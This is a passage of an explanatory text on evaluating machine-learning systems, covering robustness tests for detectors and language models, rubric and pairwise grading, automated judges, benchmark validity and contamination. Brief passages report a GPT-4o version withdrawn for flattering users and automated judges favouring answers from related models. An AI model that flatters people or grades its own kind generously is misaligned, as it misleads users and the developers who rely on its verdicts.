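A model can have such faults and still score well on an ordinary test. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model they had trained on film reviews. It rated 91.5 percent of the real reviews containing a negation correctly, but it failed 84.8 percent of the sentences with the negation at the end. Another version of BERT, trained to recognise when two questions mean the same thing, was more accurate than humans on the standard test set, but it failed 69 percent of simple rewordings, such as putting "Do you think" in front of a question.

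These percentages depend on the templates, so they don't measure how often a service makes errors in use. A service can fail every sentence of a pattern that customers hardly ever write. A low failure rate doesn't prove much either. None of the three services rated "I am a black woman" as negative, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

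The method finds bugs that other testing misses. Microsoft's own team spent about five hours using CheckList on its service, which had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The team ran some 20 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing the question-matching model. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the difference between the first and last groups is large compared with the variation within them. Most of the benefit came from the list, which told people what to test.

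The services of 2019 did a much narrower job than a current assistant, so their failure rates are of historical interest, but the three kinds of test still apply. For example, a tester can ask an assistant for a cake recipe, then ask again and add "I'm allergic to nuts". Any nuts in the first recipe should be gone from the second, and searching for the names of nuts will catch most failures.

### Requirements based on what people can see

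The fog requirement covers people who are "clearly visible", and somebody has to decide how much fog that allows. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets such limits by experiment, on the principle that a change which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the model's.

They first chose eight image changes that could cause accidents and that a program can apply at any strength: blur, frost, noise, contrast, brightness, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. To compare these changes on one scale, they used a formula that estimates how much visible information an image has lost. Its values range from 0, for changes that people can't see or that improve the image, to 1.

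About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. Each of the eight kinds of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the amount of change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse.

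With frost, people's accuracy held steady up to a change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91. With contrast, accuracy held steady up to 0.77, but consistency only up to 0.28. Accuracy could hold steady after consistency fell because some people's answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right.

These limits lead to two requirements for each kind of change:

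- **Correctness-preservation:** within the range where people's accuracy holds, the model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. The tester needs labels to check this.
- **Prediction-preservation:** within the range where people's answers stay consistent, the model must keep its answers as often as it does under the very smallest changes. The tester only has to compare outputs, so this works without labels.

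Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on the car question, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Models trained on ImageNet photographs lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, but one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed.

The 8-point drop is a real failure, but the half-point drops mean little. For the ImageNet model ResNet50, noise lowered accuracy by 0.45 points, with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, a model's estimated drop plus 1.645 standard errors must be zero or less. Because 1.645 standard errors was about 1 point for ResNet50, it would have had to score about 1 point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. It was already right on 99.5 percent of the clean images, so it could have gained at most half a point.

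The limits also hold only for the kind of image that people saw. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 with ImageNet photographs and 0.61 with CIFAR-10 images, so the developers of a pedestrian detector would need a new experiment with street scenes from their own cameras. That is practical, since viewing the altered images for one kind of change took only 1,000 seconds in total. A driver also watches the road for longer than a fifth of a second and can probably cope with more frost than these limits allow, so the limits are better read as a minimum.

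### Finding out what "pedestrian" includes

A detector can pass all these tests and still have learned too narrow a concept of a pedestrian. In 2019, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed extracting a widely accepted account of such concepts and using it to find gaps in datasets. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues did this with public sources in *A multi-level semantic web* (2021).

They gathered words that occur near "pedestrian" in Google Books, added related words from online dictionaries, and kept the 303 that a language model rated as closest in meaning. Grouping the words alone produced incoherent groups, one of which contained "arcade", "elderly" and "jaywalking". So they collected 1.3 million Twitter messages that combined "pedestrian" with one of the words, sorted the messages into 30 topics, and extracted statements of the form "bus hit wheelchair". This produced a network of 78 terms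 linked by 339 relations.

Barzamini and colleagues compared the network with five image datasets and noticed that four contained no wheelchairs. They added pictures of wheelchair users to a training set, and the retrained detector recognised pedestrians more accurately.

The network is useful as a checklist for datasets, but it is far from a definition of a pedestrian. Its topics include "collapsing bridge" and "Uber accident" because people tweet about the news and rarely mention obvious facts, such as that pedestrians have legs. Wheelchairs are also the first example that Delseny and colleagues thought of without any data. The method would prove its worth by finding a kind of pedestrian that no committee had considered.

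### What practitioners report

The hardest task described in the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues was dividing a requirement for the whole car into requirements for its components. Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed this, according to the longer report by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One gave the example of a car that may hit an object at most once in a billion hours. Engineers can divide such a target among the parts of the system until they reach the learned ones. Another participant could work out roughly how accurate the detector had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes to achieve that accuracy. Customers sometimes supplied clear, exact requirements that nobody could meet with the data they had sent.

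One approach is to use several sensors and algorithms, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each can then be given a requirement it can meet. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. But two cameras in the same fog don't fail independently, so both could miss the same pedestrian far more often than that.

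Another participant's team expected to start with rough requirements and learn from road tests how the car should behave. This is realistic, but a team that writes its requirements after seeing the results can easily end up requiring whatever the car already does.

The researchers carried out the interviews in 2021 and 2022, recruiting participants mainly through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The participants couldn't disclose their numerical targets, so the study doesn't show how strict the requirements are in practice. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) still warn that traditional methods for safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

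### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass these tests by giving consistent but wrong answers. A detector that never reports anybody passes the mirror test and the fog test, and an assistant that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia passes the rewording test. Even the correctness requirement of Hu and colleagues only compares a model's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals. In their small example, ResNet50 meets the requirement because it recognises the car in one of three photographs and in a third of the versions with altered brightness.

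Tests that require the output to change catch the crudest failures. If a tester pastes a person into a picture of an empty street, the detector should report that person, so a detector that never reports anybody fails. But a detector that recognises only standing people will pass if the tester pastes in only standing people.

Labels and invariants are more useful together. Suppose a detector finds 85 percent of labelled pedestrians in clear images, and adding simulated fog to those images makes it lose 2 percent of all labelled pedestrians. Its recall in that fog must be at least 83 percent, even though nobody has labelled a foggy image. But the fog test does not explain why the detector missed the other 15 percent in clear weather.

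## Judging open-ended answers

An assistant can answer every rewording of a question consistently and still not help the person who asked. A request for a cover letter or a travel plan has many acceptable answers, so a tester can't compare the output with a single reference answer. People can instead choose the better of two answers, or check one answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Both methods take a lot of time, so developers increasingly use automated judges.

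### Choosing between two answers

In a pairwise comparison, a grader sees a request and two answers, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The grader doesn't need a definition of a good answer, so the method works even for a poem in Shakespeare's style about a white horse. It also avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, so that one person gives a seven out of ten where another would give a five.

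Public arenas do this on a large scale. A visitor to a website such as Chatbot Arena types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes. The operators turn the votes into a rating *R* for each model, usually by assuming that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of having their answer preferred. If one model leads by 100 points, its chance rises to 64 percent, so visitors still prefer the other model's answer in more than a third of comparisons.

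These ratings measure what visitors like, on the questions that visitors happen to ask. A visitor who doesn't know which river is the longest may well vote for a confident but wrong answer, such as "Mississippi". People also like flattery. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, although people who tried it before the release had liked it. Votes also only compare answers with each other, so if both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the less dangerous one still wins.

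### Blind comparison with professionals' work

Graders who know the subject are harder to fool. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional delivered. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

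For 220 of these tasks, OpenAI had seven models produce the same deliverable as the professional. Other people in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's, without knowing which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The design is still one of the most careful for this kind of work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have appeared since.

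To measure how well the graders agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8 percent between two human experts and 65.7 percent between a human expert and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

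Both figures include agreement by chance. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50 percent of the time, and chance agreement is higher for a weak model that loses most comparisons. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, although Patwardhan and colleagues also attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's.

Presentation affected the graders' verdicts. Their comments showed that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work, including how the pages looked, removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

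The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the results by file type. Claude won 46 percent of comparisons with PDF files and 48 percent with slides, but only 14 percent with plain text. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting raises a model's win rate even when the content is no better. This is plausible, but the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of formatting from the difficulty of the work. Some of the preference for good layout is also legitimate, because a lawyer's client cares how a document looks.

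The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised a model could have graded its work more generously or more harshly.

GDPval's tasks also don't test whether a model can find out what a user needs, which is part of being a useful assistant. The graders rated 89 percent of the requests as well specified, and the models had one attempt with no chance to ask questions. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. A model could do well on GDPval and still assume, without asking, that someone travelling from Venice to Paris is starting in Italy rather than in Venice, California.

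### Rubrics written by experts

Marking each criterion in a rubric separately shows what was wrong with an answer, which a pairwise verdict doesn't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric asks for one overall mark, an analytic rubric asks for separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

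HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses atomic rubrics for conversations about health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* counts 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Some of the conversations are machine-generated, and the rest were written by people trying to make models fail. The model under test writes the next reply, and the grader decides which criteria it meets. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

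Here is an invented rubric for a parent who writes that a three-year-old has just swallowed a button battery:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department at once | +10 | yes | no |
| Warns against making the child vomit | +5 | no | yes |
| Suggests taking the battery's packaging along | +2 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes | yes |
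| Says it is safe to wait for symptoms | −10 | no | yes |

Answer A earns 13 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.65, and answer B earns 0. If the doctors had forgotten the last line, answer B would score 0.50, even though the child could die if a parent followed it. Setting the points is therefore a medical judgement, just as choosing the criteria is.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60, against 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also had doctors write replies, and by April 2025 its best models scored higher than the doctors. This doesn't show that the models are better at medicine. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. A long reply that mentions everything also has more chances to meet ten criteria than the two sentences a busy doctor might write.

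A follow-up, *HealthBench Professional*, comes closer to real work. Doctors had conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research, and at least three doctors wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the test has 525 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on this test even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI chose the cases partly because its current models did poorly on them, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a doctor will get a bad answer in ordinary use.

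### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A grader who follows a rubric ignores any strength or fault the rubric doesn't list. Writing a separate rubric for every task takes a lot of work, so several teams have tried to automate the writing. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested how many of the experts' criteria an automated method finds.

Karkehabadi and colleagues used legal review tasks for which experienced professionals had already written rubrics. In one task, a model has to read eight documents about a software supplier and write a memo for the committee that will approve the purchase. The experts' rubric has 73 criteria, including that the summary must state the total contract value of $43.2 million. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. A language model read the documents in several ways, such as clause by clause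 or by following one company's name from document to document, and proposed criteria each time.

The full pool of proposals covered 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria, but it was too long to use as a rubric. A program that had not seen the experts' list picked the 60 proposals it ranked highest, and these covered 34.9 percent. A selection of 60 made using the experts' list still covered 87.6 percent, so 60 proposals would have been enough. The program ranked a proposal higher the more it resembled others in the pool, which can favour several versions of a common point over a rare but important one.

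The result comes from only four tasks, and the model that proposed the criteria also decided which of them matched the experts', with no person checking its decisions. The experts' lists may also be incomplete. Still, the result suggests that it is sensible to have a model propose a long list of criteria and someone who knows the field choose from it.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts who write their own rubric also leave things out, and often notice only when they start using it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes an automatic check for each. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

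Nine people who worked with language models in industry tried the tool on a prepared task, extracting names, such as company names, from Twitter messages. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Some went back and changed earlier marks. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

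Not all of these changes are improvements. The participant with the hashtags had found an ambiguity in the criterion and needed to resolve it. But two others started by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, saw that the model often broke this rule, and then wanted to require it of only most names. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do, which is a risk whenever people set criteria after seeing the results.

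Shankar and colleagues doubt that graders' criteria would ever settle completely. They compare graders with courts, which keep refining the law as new cases arrive, and with teachers, who adjust their marking schemes as they read more exams. Their study can't confirm this, because it consisted of short sessions with nine people on a task that wasn't their own. The changes seem more likely to become rarer, then start again when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

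Later work treats drift as something to plan for. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a questionnaire for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, with questions about whether the criteria changed while the developers were tuning the judge and how they decided when to stop. A simple precaution is to revise the rubric on one batch of outputs, regrade the whole batch with the final version, and then apply that version unchanged to outputs nobody has seen. One of Shankar's participants regretted choosing criteria before looking at examples and wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 first.

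### When a rubric leaves the winner open

Even a complete and stable rubric may not determine which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B makes a single short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and two possible sets of weights are:

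| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. If the rubric permits both sets of weights, it doesn't support either winner, however accurate the scores on each criterion are.

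In general, let *x*ₖ be A's score minus B's on criterion *k*, and let *w*ₖ be that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A's lead is the sum of the products *w*ₖ*x*ₖ. The tester calculates the smallest and largest leads that any permitted set of weights can produce. A wins if the smallest is above zero, and B wins if the largest is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

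In the travel example, let *s* be the combined weight of the first two criteria. A's lead is *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, which rises from −0.40 to +0.40 as *s* goes from 0.30 to 0.70. Suppose the university decides that its visitors need to know their options and that the first two criteria must together carry at least 60 percent of the weight. A then wins by at least 0.20, and anyone who disagrees with that result can see that the university's choice of weights is what they need to dispute.

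If a rubric says that every criterion counts for something but gives no weights, answer A beats answer B only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Pan and colleagues checked how often one answer wins this way in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two answers on four criteria and also named an overall winner. It happened in 78 percent of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring every weight to lie between 20 and 40 percent decided another 2.5 percent of the comparisons. The winner differed from the person's overall choice in 3.9 percent of these additional cases, compared with 0.9 percent of those decided without that requirement.

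Rubrics probably settle most comparisons. But developers most want to compare two versions of the same assistant or two strong competitors, and these are likely to differ mainly in trade-offs, such as the one between caution and brevity.

### Automated judges

An automated judge receives the request, one or two answers, and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict or a score. It takes seconds, while a GDPval expert takes an hour, so developers can run it on every new version of a model. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader.

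*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collects the known weaknesses of such judges and presents a software package with countermeasures. Many judges favour an answer or option because of where it appears in the list, so the package shuffles the order. A judge that marks several criteria at once may let a good impression on one influence the others, so the package asks about each criterion separately. A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so the package can combine several judges by vote. A judge without enough information to decide may guess, so the package lets it reply that it cannot assess the criterion.

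Judges make more mistakes on some criteria than on others. Rao and Callison-Burch had the model Gemini 3 Flash mark chemistry students' answers that people had already marked against yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with the people on 78.0 percent of 819 decisions, and on 80.7 percent when the prompt included five marked examples. On 100 chatbot conversations, written by a model to cover a wide range of quality, it matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87 percent of the time. It was too generous overall, and it recognised only 14 percent of the replies labelled as too long. An ordinary program can check length by counting words, so there is no reason to use a language model for that.

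Replacing the judge can change the conclusion of a test. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded three systems that search the web and write research reports, using 65 questions with 931 criteria written by experts. The table shows the average scores from two judges, together with those that the creators of the test had obtained from an older judge:

| System | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
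|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

All three judges ranked Grok last. The older judge ranked OpenAI slightly ahead of Gemini, but both newer judges reversed the order. The gap between the top two was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not with Gemini 3 Flash. On individual criteria, the two newer judges agreed 78.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. The same reports from OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with another, so comparing scores from different judges means little.

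Judges may also favour answers from related models. The GDPval grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it graded strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. The research-report scores show no such pattern, since Gemini's system led by more with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge than with the Gemini judge. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different company than the models under test.

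Pan and colleagues studied what judges do when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. Their test, TradeoffBench, has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition, with five yes-or-no criteria including correctness, completeness and brevity. In the main experiment, the judges saw a list, not the answers themselves. For each criterion, it stated whether A alone met it, B alone met it, or the two were equal. The instructions told the judges to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to report a tie or an undecided case. The instructions also banned counting which answer won more criteria.

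Six freely available models, working without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. They should have named no winner in the other 1,345 pairs, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner in 9 percent of these cases and GLM-4-9B in 81 percent, with the other four models in between. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers and repeated the test. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer both times, and it was always the one that won more criteria. GLM-4-9B more often chose the same position both times, whether first or second, doing so in 766 of the 1,345 cases.

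Reasoning nearly eliminates this mistake if the rule is explicit. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on similar lists. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, made no such mistake in 400 judgements, even when it had to read the answers and score the criteria itself. But without instructions on how to handle trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption its choice depended on.

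These tasks are artificial, so the percentages don't show how often judges do this in practice. A judge without a rule has to choose, so this isn't a malfunction, but the developer who reads the score doesn't know that the judge ranked, say, brevity above completeness. Pan and colleagues recommend having the judge score only the individual criteria and having an ordinary program apply the declared rule and report the undecided cases.

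That program depends on the judge's scores for the criteria. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of real answers from the MultiPref dataset for which four people had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Given the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements. It applied the rule correctly each time, but its scores for the criteria differed from the four people's and showed no conflict.

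### Is agreement with people enough?

Developers usually defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with human graders. They can argue that usefulness depends on what people find useful, so if a judge reproduces people's verdicts, it doesn't matter how it reaches them or whether a rubric supports them. This is right for some purposes. For example, a company that wants to know which of two styles of poem its customers will prefer only needs a judge that predicts their choices.

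Developers often consider a judge good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's grades on HealthBench met this standard when compared with doctors' grades. But a good judge should do better. If 82 percent of experts prefer the same deliverable on each task, two experts agree in 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5 percent of cases, close to the figure for GDPval. A judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly chosen expert 82 percent of the time. If the experts were instead unanimous on some tasks and evenly divided on the rest, with the same 70.5 percent agreement between them, even the best judge would reach only about 71 percent. So a judge that meets the developers' standard may still be as much as 11 points below the best possible rate.

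It also matters whose verdicts the judge reproduces. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers on three criteria and gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule, under which an answer wins only if it is no worse on any criterion, to each person's own scores. In 2,707 comparisons, the result contradicted that person's overall verdict 16 times, or 0.6 percent. When they replaced the person's scores with the average of the other three people's, the number rose to 780, or 28.8 percent. The first figure may be low partly because people adjust their scores to fit the answer they already prefer. But the second shows that even a judge that perfectly predicted other graders' scores would be a poor guide to what one particular user prefers.

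A judge and the experts can also make the same mistake, as annotators can. For example, both might overrate work with neat slides. Judges can share mistakes with each other too. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies compared work on GDPval tasks, and each pair agreed in 72 to 77 percent of cases. Comparing their verdicts is useful for checking that the results don't depend on a single judge, but all three could overrate work with a good layout.

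Average agreement, like accuracy, can hide failures on rare cases. If 5 percent of an assistant's medical answers are dangerous, a judge that misses every one of them can still agree with doctors 95 percent of the time. EvalGen separately reports the share of bad outputs that its checks reject, which would be zero for this judge, and the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue more broadly that agreement with a chosen reference covers only one aspect of whether a score is valid, meaning that it supports the use people make of it. A developer should still measure agreement, because a judge that fails this test is useless. This takes many human scores, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) provides a public collection of 9,217 scores that doctors gave to clinical answers, on which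 developers can test their judges. The collection covers diagnosis, patient management and similar tasks, so a judge that passes would still need a separate check before anyone used it to grade replies to worried parents.

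## Whether a test score supports a claim about use

Suppose a developer tells a furniture retailer that its assistant scored 92 percent on a test of 2,000 questions and will therefore serve the retailer's customers well. Even if every reference answer is right and the judge makes no mistakes, the 92 percent only describes the assistant's answers to those 2,000 questions. Getting from there to the customers takes four more claims, each with its own assumption:

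| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| The assistant would get about 92 percent of further questions of the same kind right | It had no prior exposure to the test, and the questions are a large enough random sample of their kind |
| It would get about as many of the customers' questions right | The test questions resemble the customers' questions |
| It is good at helping these customers | Right answers on the test measure the kind of help that customers need |
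| It will help them well next month, when nobody is testing it | It behaves in use as it does under test |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow this way of breaking down a claim from the theory of psychological and educational testing. In their terms, generalization is the step to further cases from the same source, extrapolation is the step to other tests, and conceptualization is the step to the task itself. Deciding to use a model takes a further step, which depends on the harm its errors would do, its fairness to different groups and its wider effects.

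Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion somebody draws from a score, not of the test. The retailer could validly use a test to choose the better of two assistants, even though the same test doesn't show how many customers will get a wrong answer. They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

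### Content, construct and predictive validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything that matters about the quality it is meant to measure. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons leaves out people who are sitting or mostly hidden, so recall on that subset has low content validity for the claim that a car will detect everyone it might hit. A test of exam questions leaves out most of what people ask an assistant for, including cover letters, travel plans and help with questions too vague to answer without asking for clarification.

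Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a flight-booking test for AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with other software) in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. Presumably the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking alone. A detector's score can also partly measure errors in the labels, as with the misplaced boxes in the Caltech dataset.

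Construct validity is harder to check for an assistant than for a pedestrian detector, because people can see whether a figure is a pedestrian but can't directly observe "helpfulness" or "reasoning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists use. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others (convergent validity), and the scores should be less closely related to scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If an assistant's "helpfulness" score rises and falls with the length of its answers, the test may mostly measure length.

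Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts what happens in use. The developers of a detector could check whether versions with higher recall need fewer emergency interventions from safety drivers. The retailer could check whether fewer customers come back with the same problem when it switches to a higher-scoring assistant. This evidence is the most direct, but it is available only after people have used several versions, and a handful allows only a rough comparison.

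A low average error may not be enough to predict performance in use. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) cites research by Uhlemann and colleagues on predicting where pedestrians will walk. They found that the average distance between predicted and actual positions doesn't show whether a model is suitable for automated driving. They also had to consider how long the model takes to compute a prediction and how well it predicts difficult movements.

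### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers support the claims they make for tests of language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for new benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. These are some of the results:

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
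|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence or argument for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. At least 27 percent of the benchmarks drew some or all of their questions from whatever dataset was easily available. This can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME questions is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

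The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as widely used ones.

A benchmark with gaps can still support a modest claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

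### Prior exposure to the test

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many test questions and their answers also appear. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for it even if it couldn't answer a similar new question. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a share *c* of the test questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is *a*. Then:

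score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Suppose a system scores 92 percent on a test and answers every question that leaked into its training data correctly. Its accuracy on unseen questions is 90 percent if a fifth of the test leaked, and 84 percent if half did. The developer often can't tell which is closer to the truth, because copies and paraphrases of the questions are hard to find in the training data.

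A detector can also be exposed to test material during training. If developers divide the frames of a video at random between the training and test sets, the same person in the same coat will appear in both. They can prevent this by keeping all the frames from each journey in the same set.

Leaks can happen without intent to cheat, but developers also have reasons to want high scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong score on the problems. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the promise, though this doesn't show that it broke it.

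The average score doesn't reveal contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 older models on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, with 72 newer models on a harder version. The newer models scored higher despite the harder questions, but the averages don't show whether they had improved or had already seen the questions. The paper recommends publishing every model's answer to every question so that others can look for suspicious patterns.

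The most useful check for whether test questions have leaked into training data is to write new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which probably means the originals had leaked. But a drop can also come from small differences between the old and new questions, as happened with ImageNet.

### Rankings and error rates

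Freiesleben and Zezulka examine what a benchmark score supports using ImageNet, for years the main measure of progress in image recognition. Researchers had repeatedly chosen new designs because they scored well on the same images, which could have inflated the scores even without any leak of test data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new images in the same way as the originals. The models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

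The more accurate recent models lost less accuracy on the new images. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the most recent models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. Even a careful attempt to copy a test produced noticeably different scores.

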